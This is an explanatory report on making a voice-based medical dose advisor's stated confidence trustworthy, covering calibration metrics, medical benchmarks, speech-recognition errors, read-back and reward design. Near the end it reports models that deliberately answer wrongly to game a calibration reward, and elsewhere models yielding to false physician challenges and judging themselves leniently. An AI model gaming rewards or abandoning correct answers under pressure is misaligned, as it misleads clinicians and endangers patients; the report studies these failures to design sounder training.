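Advisor A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the two wrong doses from the eight right ones. Advisor B has a worse expected calibration error (ECE), because all its 95% answers were right and all its 20% answers were wrong, but it is far more useful. With a pharmacist five minutes away and the earlier threshold of 85%, A would refer all ten questions to the pharmacist, while B would refer only the two it got wrong.

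The last row of the table gives the AUROC, a measure of discrimination. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. A company could truthfully advertise a very low ECE for an advisor whose AUROC was 0.5, so a hospital should ask for both.

### Where the number comes from

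The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. The model writes a percentage after its answer, and the software can read that percentage without speaking it aloud. This adds only a few words, but the percentage is also generated text and may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), so the software can look up how probable the chosen tokens were. These probabilities are easy to interpret when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test. They are harder to interpret for a dose, because "1,080 mg" and "one thousand and eighty milligrams" split the probability although they mean the same thing. Companies also don't always release token probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could not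 get them for GPT-5.

They did compare stated confidence with token probability in four other models, using medical exam questions from which they had removed the right answer. The models should have chosen "insufficient information". Llama 3 did so 16% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 97%, while its token probability averaged 28%, much closer to its accuracy. But GPT-4o was right 38% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 86% and an average token probability of 88%. Token probabilities can therefore be as overconfident as stated percentages.

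A third method samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they agree. Agreement can mislead when every sample repeats the same mistake. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, used a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to sample eight answers to each question in MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and on 100 of those (13.4%) the shared answer was wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

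Wang and colleagues then had the system search for evidence against each unanimous answer and answer again. Wrong answers changed 14–27% of the time and right ones 3–6%, so a change was a useful warning, but most wrong answers stayed the same. When they combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9%, but it withheld its answers to the rest.

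The fourth method uses the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing each token. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the answer will be wrong. A probe runs almost instantly, but building one requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

A spoken reply should begin within about a second, which rules out some of these methods. The table is a judgement based on the steps each method requires.

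| Signal | Fits within a second? |
|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Yes, if the system writes the whole short answer before speaking |
| Token probabilities | Yes, because the model computes them anyway |
| Agreement between samples | Yes for short answers that run in parallel, no if each needs long reasoning |
| Probe of internal states | Yes |
| Search for counter-evidence | Probably not, because it needs a search and a second round of answers |

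A slower check could run in the background. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes a voice model, opened to developers in September 2026, that can listen and speak at the same time and pass harder reasoning to another model. But as with Google's Planner, the result may arrive after the doctor has heard the dose, so the advisor will usually have to rely on the quick signals for the first number it speaks.

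### How well models judge their medical answers

Tahermazandarani and colleagues published one of the fullest comparisons in August 2026. They asked five models to answer 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and give a confidence rating for each answer. The last column shows the share of each model's wrong answers that had a confidence rating above 80%.

| Model | Answers right | Average confidence | ECE | Wrong answers above 80% confidence |
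|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 0.040 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 0.119 | 83% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 75% | 91% | 0.171 | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 0.193 | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 0.489 | 99% |

GPT-5 was the only model that was not overconfident on average, and it rarely gave a wrong answer with high confidence (80% or more). That is a large improvement on the older models. But its average confidence was 81%, so many of its right answers may also have fallen below 80%, and the published figures don't show how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

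The researchers also added warnings to the questions, the strongest of which said the information might be insufficient and asked for a cautious answer. Confidence barely changed, falling from 81% to 80% for GPT-5. They count this as a failure, but no information was missing and accuracy stayed about the same. Still, the result suggests that telling an advisor to be careful will do little to lower its confidence.

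Removing the right answer from the options was a fairer test. GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" only 19% of the time, half as often as GPT-4o. But its average confidence fell to 69%, and it gave a confidence of 80% or less for about three-quarters of its wrong choices, compared with about a third for GPT-4o. Its stated confidence gave some warning even when it failed to choose "insufficient information", which is a reason to have a separate program act on that number instead of relying on the model to decline.

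How often a model declines to answer also depends on how the option to decline is worded. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, May 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, again with the right answer removed. On difficult real cases from an American medical journal, GPT-5.2 declined about 50% of the time when the option read "None of the above", 25% when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". When given both of the first two options, it chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. The researchers suspect the cause is training on human feedback, which rewards models for seeming helpful.

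That order is unfortunate for a voice advisor, which needs to say "I need assistance" in a handover but can rarely give "none of the above" as a sensible reply to a spoken question. Larger models were more accurate, but the gap between how well they picked right answers and how well they declined to pick wrong ones generally widened with size.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested newer models in July 2026. One test cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and looked for confident replies that ignored the gap. Two other tests used 300 MedQA questions, one with the right option removed and the other with the patient description removed.

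| Model | Confident reply to a cut-off message | Wrong choice, right option removed | Wrong choice, patient description removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Grok 4.3 | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 14% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 8% | 13% |

All four models answered at least 92% of ordinary MedQA questions correctly, so lack of medical knowledge explains little of this. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in conversation and worst on the multiple-choice tests, so exam results are a poor guide to how a model will handle an incomplete spoken question.

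Four AI models judged the conversations, and the first column excludes verdicts from judges made by the same company as the model being judged. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, its own rate of overconfident replies was 14% instead of 30%. Two independent clinicians were generally stricter than the AI judges. On a sample of 50 replies, the clinicians found 52% and 70% acceptable, while the AI judges found 66–84% acceptable, so the true rates of overconfidence are probably higher than those in the table.

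The cuts were also crude. Of the 33 shortened messages that Afrasyab checked, 24 ended mid-word and 14 could still be answered. This is a flaw in a written benchmark, but a message that stops mid-word closely resembles a spoken question cut off by an alarm.

Most of these results come from multiple-choice tests, which may overstate how well an advisor can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A doctor who asks aloud for a dose doesn't give the advisor a list of answers to choose from. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that every tested model was overconfident, and more so when it had to compose an answer than when it could choose from a list. Larger models were no less overconfident.

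In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who graded answers abstained more often as the questions got harder, as they had been instructed to. AI graders could also abstain, but not all of them did so more often on harder questions.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Since instructions have little effect, several groups have trained models to give better numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use a method that needs only questions with known answers:

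1. The model answers a question and begins to write its confidence.
2. The software reads the probability that the model gives to each possible number from 0 to 100.
3. It checks whether the answer was right.
4. It calculates a penalty from those probabilities and adjusts the model to make the penalty smaller.

The penalty is a version of the Brier score. If *qᵢ* is the probability of writing the number *i*, and *y* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

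penalty = Σ *qᵢ* × (*y* − *i*/100)²

Suppose the model's answer is wrong, and the model was 60% likely to write "90" as its confidence and 40% likely to write "50". The penalty is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.586. If the model had been certain to write "50", the penalty would have been only 0.25, so training shifts probability towards the lower number. After a right answer, training shifts probability towards the higher number.

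These opposing pushes balance at the honest number. If the model is right with probability *t* on questions of some kind and always states *p*, its average penalty is

*t*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *t*)*p*² = (*p* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*)

The second term doesn't depend on the stated probability, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *t*. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 if the stated probability is 70%, 0.25 if it is 50% and 0.30 if it is 100%. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

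Li and colleagues trained three small models on one set of general-knowledge questions and tested them on five. Average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen. Llama's ECE fell by more than 90% on the training set but hardly changed on one of the new sets (0.147 to 0.139), so a developer can't assume that a model trained on trivia will be well calibrated about doses. The models also got better at using "high", "medium" and "low", although their training had used only numerical confidence. That would suit an advisor that speaks its confidence as a word.

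Reinforcement learning reaches a similar goal by having the model write several complete responses to each question, scoring each one with a program, and training the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer with stated confidence *p*, and −*p*² for a wrong one. This equals *y* − (*y* − *p*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model earns one point for being right, minus the Brier penalty. The reward therefore favors correct answers as well as accurate confidence. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, while a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, even though its stated confidence is just as accurate.

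| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 70% | 88.6% | 3.9% |

The trained model must have learned to separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, because its Brier score was 0.166. A model that stated about 36% every time could also have had a low ECE, but its Brier score would have been 0.230 (0.358 × 0.642). The trained model was wrong on nearly two-thirds of the questions, which were difficult factual ones, so these figures can't show how well the method would work in an advisor that is wrong only one time in 20.

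Guo, Gu and colleagues also trained a model to write a special "uncertain" marker at the point in its reasoning where doubt arises. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. The model received an extra penalty if it used the marker more than twice.

With these rewards, if the chance of being right is *t*, omitting the marker earns 5*t* − 2(1 − *t*) on average and using it earns 3.5*t*. Using the marker therefore gives the higher reward only when *t* is below 57%, a threshold much too low for a dose. To raise the threshold to 90%, a developer who kept the other rewards would have to increase the penalty for an unmarked error from 2 to 13.5.

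Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% after training. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, perhaps partly because the untrained model often failed to end with an answer in the required form. A probe that read the model's internal states at the marker was then used to determine whether to look for more information. In one test, the trained model with the probe caught 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% for the untrained model with a probe.

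The uncertainty marker is useful for speech because it shows where the doubt is. If it came just before the patient's weight in the model's reasoning, the advisor could ask about the weight. The software would have to remove the marker before sending the text to the speech synthesiser. But a fast advisor that answers without written reasoning would have few places to put the marker.

Another method, LACIE, trains the model on a listener's reaction. A second model plays a listener who doesn't know the right answer and accepts or rejects each reply according to how sure it sounds. Training favours right answers that the listener accepts and wrong ones that it rejects. This suits a voice advisor because it trains the whole manner of the reply, not just a stated confidence score. Li and colleagues found that LACIE lowered Llama's average ECE only from 0.277 to 0.239, a much smaller reduction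 than their own method achieved. But ECE measures the stated score, so the comparison favours a method that trains that score directly.

The weak point is the simulated listener, which has no alarm sounding or nurse waiting and may treat "probably" as a stronger warning than a busy doctor would. A developer could make it more realistic by building it from clinicians' recorded decisions and by penalising an accepted wrong dose much more heavily than a rejected correct one.

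### Errors that enter through the microphone

All of this training concerns questions that reached the model correctly, but many questions asked in an emergency won't. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (Moser, Stanic and Sariyar, 2025) tested six German speech recognisers on 99 synthetic emergency conversations, mixed with four kinds of noise at five levels. It counted errors in medical terms separately, because a wrong drug name matters more than a missing "the".

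| Condition | Rise in the medical word error rate |
|---|---|
| Background talking, compared with traffic | 0.9 points |
| Inside an ambulance, compared with traffic | 1.9 points |
| Crowded indoor space, compared with traffic | 6.7 points |
| Speech slightly louder than the noise (3 decibels), compared with the quietest setting | 5.7 points |
| Noise louder than the speech, compared with the quietest setting | 16.7 points |

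In the crowded space, speech recognisers turned "intravenous" into "intranasal" and "oxygen mask" into "oxygen mass". "Oxygen mass" is harmless nonsense, but some seizure drugs are given intranasally, so a language model would have no cue to flag "intranasal" as an error.

The worst system was the one adapted to rescue conversations, using less than two hours of recordings. The best was trained on thousands of hours of Swiss and standard German. Training on medical speech can help when there is enough of it. *MDwAIstScheduler* (2026) reports that the medical recogniser MedASR had about one-fortieth of the delay of general-purpose recognisers and preserved clinical content better, because most of its mistakes were not in drug names.

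Even these medical measures can miss the error in the seizure example. Moser and colleagues counted diagnoses, procedures and drugs, so their medical error rate would not include "eighty" transcribed in place of "eighteen". They also measured how similar each transcript was to the original in overall meaning. This similarity fell only slightly in the worst noise, and a transcript with one wrong number would score almost perfectly.

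Noise can also add words to a transcript. *Beyond WER* (2026) compared clean and noisy versions of the same clinical conversations and found that recognisers sometimes transcribed background sound as speech, which put unsupported symptoms or medicines into the notes. An advisor's transcript could similarly include a statement that a child already takes phenytoin when nobody has mentioned it.

*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites evidence that speech recognition errors affect people with non-native accents or speech disorders more than others. It also notes that dose quantities are especially prone to error in audio because the listener can't see the packaging.

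In a chained design, none of the four confidence signals can detect a misheard weight, because the model receives only the recogniser's text. If that text wrongly gives the weight as 80 kg, all eight samples would give the same dose for 80 kg, and a probe would show nothing unusual.

Many recognisers, however, can list alternative transcripts with a probability for each. If the recogniser gave "eighteen" 70% and "eighty" 30%, the system could draw its eight samples from both transcripts in those proportions. Five or six answers would then be 1,080 mg and two or three would be 3,000 mg, and the disagreement would show that the weight was uncertain. This works only if the recogniser gives both transcripts a substantial probability. If it wrongly gave "eighty" 99%, the doctor would have to catch the error, for example when the advisor reads the weight back.

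### The same questions in text and in speech

A model can be less accurate when it hears a question than when it reads it. The cleanest measurement of this loss is in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, by Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), who gave OpenAI's gpt-realtime the same 500 MedQA questions as text and as synthetic speech. It got 3.4 percentage points fewer right in audio, and 5.1 points fewer when each question began with a phrase such as "I'm really scared about this". The voice was clear and there was no noise, so the loss would probably be larger in a resuscitation room.

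Comparisons between a company's best text model and its voice model show far bigger gaps. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, September 2025) reported that GPT-5 answered 74.8% of competition mathematics problems correctly in text, while GPT-realtime answered 6.1% correctly in speech. On simple factual questions, GPT-5 scored 48.3% and GPT-realtime 27.4%. Voice systems that began to respond within 1.5 seconds averaged about 10% across all tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-realtime are different models, and GPT-5 had time to reason, so most of the gap probably reflects speed and design rather than errors in hearing the question. Dose calculations are also much easier than competition mathematics.

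*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) found a similar pattern on 278 practical tasks. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text, while voice agents completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with noise and varied accents. Noise and accents lowered completion rates, but the gap between text and clean audio was larger. Newer voice models such as GPT-Live-1 may have narrowed that gap by passing hard questions to a stronger model.

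Using one model to reason and another to speak can introduce errors. Lin and colleagues built a system in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model turned it into speech. The system was more accurate than the ordinary voice systems but much less accurate than GPT-5 in text, and its spoken answers sometimes did not match their source. In an advisor built like this, a confidence of 98% would apply to the reasoning model's dose, which might not be the dose the doctor heard.

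None of these studies measured confidence on spoken questions. If a model is well calibrated on written questions but loses five points of accuracy in audio without changing its confidence, it becomes five points overconfident. Developers would have to measure calibration on recordings from the places where doctors will use the advisor, and grade each dose against the weight the doctor actually said. They would also need separate figures for different accents, because an advisor could be well calibrated across a whole hospital and still be overconfident with doctors whose "eighteen" it often mishears.

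## Behaviours that can be trained and tested

The advisor needs both a reliable measure of its own confidence and rules for what it says aloud. The table lists eight proposed rules, each with an example from the seizure and a condition under which the advisor fails. They are not an established standard, and nobody has tested them as a set. The examples use the American guideline and a child who weighs 18 kg.

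| Rule | Example | The advisor fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Read back the one input that determines the answer | "Eighteen, one-eight?" | It gives a dose for a doubtful weight that nobody has confirmed, or speaks one number and uses another |
| Give the action first, then at most one specific reason for doubt | "One thousand and eighty milligrams over five minutes. Your protocol may use forty per kilo." | Anything comes before the action, or it gives two reasons |
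| Name the check that would settle the doubt | "Check your protocol." | Clinicians who hear the answer can't say what to check |
| Use a few fixed phrases, each tied to a measured accuracy | "Check", then the item | Answers with that phrase are right more or less often than its band allows |
| Drop generic disclaimers | Silence after the dose | It speaks a caution that would fit any answer |
| Correct an earlier answer at once | "Stop. Correct dose: one thousand and eighty milligrams, for eighteen kilos." | It waits for another question, or leaves out the new dose |
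| Keep the stated confidence when a challenge brings no new fact | "Still one thousand and eighty: sixty per kilo, eighteen kilos." | A bare contradiction changes its dose or confidence, or a relevant new fact doesn't |
| Hand over with a summary and a stated wait | "Calling pharmacy, about two minutes." | The summary omits a key fact or adds a false one, or the advisor gives no wait |

### Reading back the weight

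Hospitals already teach read-back to staff. In an example from *Tool: Check-Back (or Repeat-Back)*, published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), one person calls out a falling blood pressure of "80/48 down from 90/60". A colleague repeats the numbers, and the first speaker says "Correct".

Read-back catches errors. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, tested it at three healthcare organisations, where laboratory staff who phoned in critical results asked the recipient to repeat them. The staff caught and corrected 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%), including six in 95 calls to physicians. The request and the repetition took 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error caught. Reading back a weight is quicker. If each exchange took three seconds and an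 advisor misheard 3.5% of weights, read-back would take about 86 seconds for each error caught.

Busy teams often skip the step. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, a study of trauma resuscitation, staff completed the loop for 73.5% of 151 medication orders and 13 of 21 blood orders. The study began after an incomplete spoken order led a team to give O-positive blood to a young woman with O-negative blood.

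*The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* found that this kind of exchange made up a small share of trauma teams' talk, and a smaller share with real patients than in simulations. Most confirmations were just "yes" or "OK". An advisor therefore can't count on the doctor to read back the dose it states. It should accept only "yes" or the repeated number as confirmation, because the doctor may have said "OK" to the nurse.

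Staff also find it hard to know what to repeat. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery*, a survey of 92 providers at one hospital, lists this as one of the greatest obstacles to teaching readbacks. Software can identify what to repeat by replacing each input with its most likely mishearing and recalculating the dose. Changing the weight from "eighteen" to "eighty" raises the levetiracetam dose from 1,080 mg to 3,000 mg, while changing the seizure's length from fifteen minutes to fifty leaves the dose unchanged. The advisor should therefore read back the weight.

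Voice systems are poor at capturing spoken details when developers leave the method to the model. In *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), simulated callers gave voice agents names, codes, dates and other details in 200 tasks. Each task ran in ordinary conditions, in heavy noise, and with interruptions and restarts. A text agent completed every task, but each of the four voice set-ups succeeded in all three conditions on only 14–41% of tasks. A prompt specifying exactly when to ask for spelling, read details back and confirm them raised that share by 14–31 percentage points and added 21–28 seconds per call. A dose advisor should also have a fixed script, but a much shorter one that covers a single number.

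Agents that checked a wrong value ended with the right one only 24–37% of the time, even though the callers were cooperative and spelled accurately. The agents often repeated the error or made up a replacement. Recovery was 26% when they only read the value back, 24% when they only asked for spelling and 35% when they did both, which favours saying "eighteen" and "one-eight" together. No system checked more often with the caller voice it understood worst, so the rule shouldn't depend on the model detecting that it has trouble with an accent.

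Medication names were the hardest items. The agents succeeded on them in all three conditions in under 2% of attempts, compared with 60% for dates. However, the agents had no list of possible drugs, which a hospital could supply. If the drug name is less certain than the weight, the advisor should read back the name.

Read-back can also fail because the voice says the wrong thing. *EVA-Bench* (2026) records a voice model reading a ten-digit number as nine digits and another saying "S 915" for flight SK915 three times in a row. If an advisor's calculator used 80 kg while its voice said "eighteen", the doctor of an 18 kg patient would confirm the weight and still get the wrong dose. A tester therefore has to compare the audio with the number in the calculator, because the text may look correct.

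*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) scores a pilot's read-back by checking each part separately. For an instruction to turn, the parts are the action, direction, heading and aircraft's call sign. An "ehm" is harmless, but an omitted heading is an error even if the rest of the read-back matches the instruction. The same method could work for the advisor. The parts would be the number and the unit, plus the drug if that was in doubt, and one wrong part would fail the whole read-back.

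To train the system to find the doubtful words, a developer could adapt the method of Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*. They used recordings of meetings and dinner parties from two microphones, one across the room and one close to the speaker:

1. The same speech recogniser transcribes both recordings.
2. Software lines up the two transcripts and marks where they differ.
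3. A small model learns to predict those places from the distant recording alone.
4. In use, the system asks the speaker to repeat only the words it has flagged.

This teaches the model to identify the errors that a clearer repetition would fix, rather than all errors. Repeating only the flagged words cut word errors by up to 24%. For an advisor, the recordings would be of doctors saying weights and drug names in a quiet room and a noisy one. Synthetic speech can replace the quiet recordings.

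When set so that 70% of its flags were correct, the method still found only 10% to 49% of the errors, depending on the recordings. It also depends on the speaker being able to repeat the words in better conditions, but in a resuscitation room the alarm may still be sounding. Asking for separate digits helps, because "one-eight" and "eight-zero" differ much more than "eighteen" and "eighty".

### What a question does to the listener

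Medical AI systems often give advice when they should ask a question. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes how ChatGPT, given the message "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" in July 2026, immediately wrote a long reply instead of asking the few questions that would show whether food poisoning was a safe assumption. *MedClarify* (2026), which introduces an AI agent that asks follow-up questions about a case, reports that missing key information raises models' diagnostic errors by up to 10–15 percentage points.

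But asking a question first also changes how people treat the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat, and written advice from an AI assistant. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two-thirds of the assistant's answers broke one of the stated requirements.

| | No questions | After two questions |
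|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Advice with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing the advice | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Questions from the assistant made people more likely to accept its advice, whether it was correct or faulty. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty advice was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them, so people became hardly any better at telling the two apart. They were also more likely to accept an error on a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than on another topic (43%).

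A doctor who has just confirmed the child's weight may similarly assume that the rest of the advisor's calculation is right, and so might be less likely to notice a wrong dose per kilo. The advisor could therefore state the dose per kilo, which nobody has checked, along with the total, as in "One thousand and eighty milligrams, at sixty per kilo". Adding "at sixty per kilo" takes 1.6 seconds. The study used written answers about ordinary purchases and plans, with no time limit, so the effect on a doctor may be larger or smaller. The result is still a reason for the advisor to ask a question only when the reply could change the dose.

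### The answer, the reason and the check

The advisor should start with whatever the doctor needs to do next. This mostly avoids a conflict with research on memory, which suggests that a busy listener is more likely to forget a closing caveat than an opening one. When the doubt is serious enough to delay the drug, the next action is the check, so the advisor asks "Eighteen, one-eight?" first and the dose waits. When the dose should go ahead anyway, the advisor gives the dose first, then one short reason. A doubt about the protocol should not delay the dose, since both 1,080 mg and 720 mg are current guideline doses. A trial could compare the two orders.

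The advisor should give only one reason for doubt because listening takes time and because extra hedges in the spoken weather forecasts had no clear effect on listeners' decisions. If it has several doubts, it should say the one that, if resolved, would most reduce the expected harm. It can show the rest on the screen.

To train these habits, a developer can pair an answer that follows the rule with one that breaks it, both to the same recorded question, and adjust the model to make the first more likely. Each faulty answer should contain only one fault, such as a second reason or a missing check. Otherwise the model may learn only that shorter answers are better.

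Software can test the order and count the reasons, but people have to test whether the check is clear. Ten clinicians could hear each answer once, over background noise, and then say what they would check. A reasonable pass mark is nine of the ten naming the right item.

To test for generic disclaimers, the tester takes the caution from one answer and attaches it to an answer that involves a different uncertainty. The caution fails if it still makes sense there, as "Use your clinical judgement" always would. "Check the child's weight" passes because it makes no sense after a question about which drug to give. Training is simple because most generic disclaimers come from the developer's instructions to the model, and the developer can put those disclaimers on the sign-up page or the screen instead.

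### Phrases with a measured meaning

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to rate its confidence using one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. That works for a machine-readable rating, but a doctor would struggle to distinguish ten phrases. "Almost certain" would also cover both answers that are wrong one time in ten and answers that are wrong one time in a thousand. A dose advisor needs fewer phrases, with narrower ranges near 100%.

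| What the doctor hears | Share of such answers that must be right |
|---|---|
| The dose alone | At least 98% |
| The dose, then "Check" and the item | 85–98% |
| "No safe dose yet. Calling pharmacy." | Below 85%, so the advisor withholds the dose |

These bands apply after the advisor has asked about anything the doctor can settle in a few seconds. The 85% figure comes from the earlier example of a pharmacist five minutes away. A separate program should choose the phrase from the confidence score, as in the pedestrian navigation design, so the model can't soften the wording for a senior doctor.

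Testing the top band takes many answers. If the advisor gives 149 correct plain answers in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 98% of such answers are right, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.05. But an advisor that is right 99% of the time has only a 22% chance of passing this test. A longer test that allows a few errors would be fairer. The tester should also run the test separately for different accents.

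### Corrections and challenges

When one program speaks and a slower one checks what it said, a correction may arrive after the nurse has started the infusion. The advisor should then interrupt, starting with "stop", because a 3,000 mg dose given over five minutes delivers 10 mg every second. The correction should leave out the wrong number, since a doctor who hears only part of "not three thousand" might take it as confirmation.

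A developer can train the advisor to announce corrections by sending them at random moments in simulated conversations and rewarding it for announcing them quickly. In the test, a correction arrives ten seconds after the advisor states a dose, while the doctor is talking to the nurse. The advisor passes if it starts speaking within a second, states the new dose and repeats it until somebody confirms. Tests should also include checks that find no error, because an advisor that keeps saying "Stop" when the dose is correct would be worse than a silent one.

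Models also change answers they should keep. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models and 500 medical questions. When a user made a false claim after a model had answered correctly, the models changed their answers to agree 7.0% of the time on average. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.4% to 14.1%.

Models gave in most often when the user contradicted them without evidence (8.7% of claims), and less often when the user cited several invented sources (5.7%). Their written reasoning suggests that they examined the sources critically. Users who claimed to be physicians were the most persuasive, and the odds of a model giving in to them were 2.62 times as high as for laypeople. An advisor may therefore be especially likely to give in when a consultant says only "No, that's too low."

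Access to the hospital's protocol may not stop the advisor from giving in. Models gave in 6.3% of the time when their instructions included the verified answer, compared with 7.8% when they didn't.

All the challenges in that experiment were false, but a real doctor who objects may well be right. A rule that made the advisor hold firm every time would be dangerous, so the test uses pairs of recordings. In one, the doctor says "That's too low", and the advisor should keep its dose and its confidence. In the other, the doctor says "He's eight kilos, not eighteen", and the advisor should change the dose to 480 mg. It passes only if it gets both right. Training should use similar pairs, with equal rewards for holding firm and for changing, so that the advisor can't score well by always doing the same thing. Ping and colleagues found that how often models gave in varied more between questions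 than between models, so the test needs to cover many drugs and doses.

### Handing over

The summary can be much shorter than the earlier 14-second example. For the seizure, the advisor might take about five seconds to tell the pharmacist, "Child, confirmed eighteen kilos, fifteen-minute seizure, two benzodiazepine doses given. Which levetiracetam dose?"

Developers can train the advisor to summarise a case for the pharmacist by using simulated conversations that contain a known list of facts. A program compares the summary with the list and deducts points for each missing or invented item. It should deduct far more for an invented drug than for a missing detail, because the pharmacist can ask about a missing detail. In the test, the summary must include the patient's weight, the drugs already given and the question, and it must not add anything that wasn't said in the conversation. The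 wait time the advisor states should be within a minute of the actual wait.

### A reward for training

Separate exercises can teach each rule, but the advisor has only a few seconds, so following one rule leaves less time for the others. Reinforcement learning could train the advisor on all the rules together by scoring each simulated conversation. The point values below are illustrative, and *c* is the confidence the advisor reports to the software.

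| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 − (1 − *c*)² |
| Wrong answer | −*c*² |
| Each second of talk | −0.02 |
| Each minute of waiting for a human | −0.2 |
| The simulated clinician gives a wrong dose | −10 |

The first two rows reward correctness and calibration together, as in the training described earlier. If the advisor is right with probability *t* and reports that probability honestly, it earns an average of *t*² points from these two rows combined. The penalty per minute is higher for talking than for waiting because talking takes up the doctor's attention.

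In the earlier example, the dose had a 69% chance of being right because the weight was uncertain. If the advisor answers at once and the clinician follows its advice, the average score is 0.69² − 0.07 − 3.1, or about −2.7. If the advisor takes three seconds to confirm the weight and is then 98% sure, the score is 0.98² − 0.13 − 0.2, or about 0.6. Training would therefore make the advisor more likely to ask about the weight.

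A model will also learn to score well without helping anyone if the reward allows it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that deliberately answers wrongly so that its low confidence will be accurate. If a developer doubles the weight on calibration, a right answer given with confidence *c* scores 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² and a wrong one scores −2*c*². A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence would then average 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or −0.12, but a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score zero. With weight *k* on calibration, this trick scores better than honest answering whenever the model's chance of being right, *t*, is below 1 − 1/*k*. Tan and colleagues prove that the reward is safe when *k* is no more than 1, and they show models using the trick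 on practical sets of questions when the reward allows it.

The table sets *k* at 1, but the 10-point penalty for a wrong dose again lets an absurd answer outscore an honest one. On the seizure question, an honest answer scores −2.7 on average, while an absurd dose with zero confidence, which any clinician would ignore, scores −0.07. The remedy is to continue the simulation until somebody treats the child. The clinician who rejects the absurd dose then waits five minutes for a pharmacist, who is wrong 5% of the time, and the score falls to about −1.6, slightly worse than an honest handover and much worse than asking about the weight.

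Tan and colleagues also propose rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, which may suit advice on drug doses. One gives *c* points for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 99% confidence then loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 in the table. Reporting the true probability still gives the highest expected score.

The advisor could also learn to ask too many questions. A needless three-second question lowers the score by only 0.06 points, so asking about the weight raises the score whenever it reduces error by more than about half a percentage point. The model would soon ask nearly every time, since a simulated clinician never gets tired of being asked. A developer could score whole emergencies of ten or more questions and make the simulated clinician less attentive after each needless one, but nobody has measured how quickly attention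 should fall. A penalty based on seconds may also teach the model to talk faster, so the penalty should depend on the number of words.

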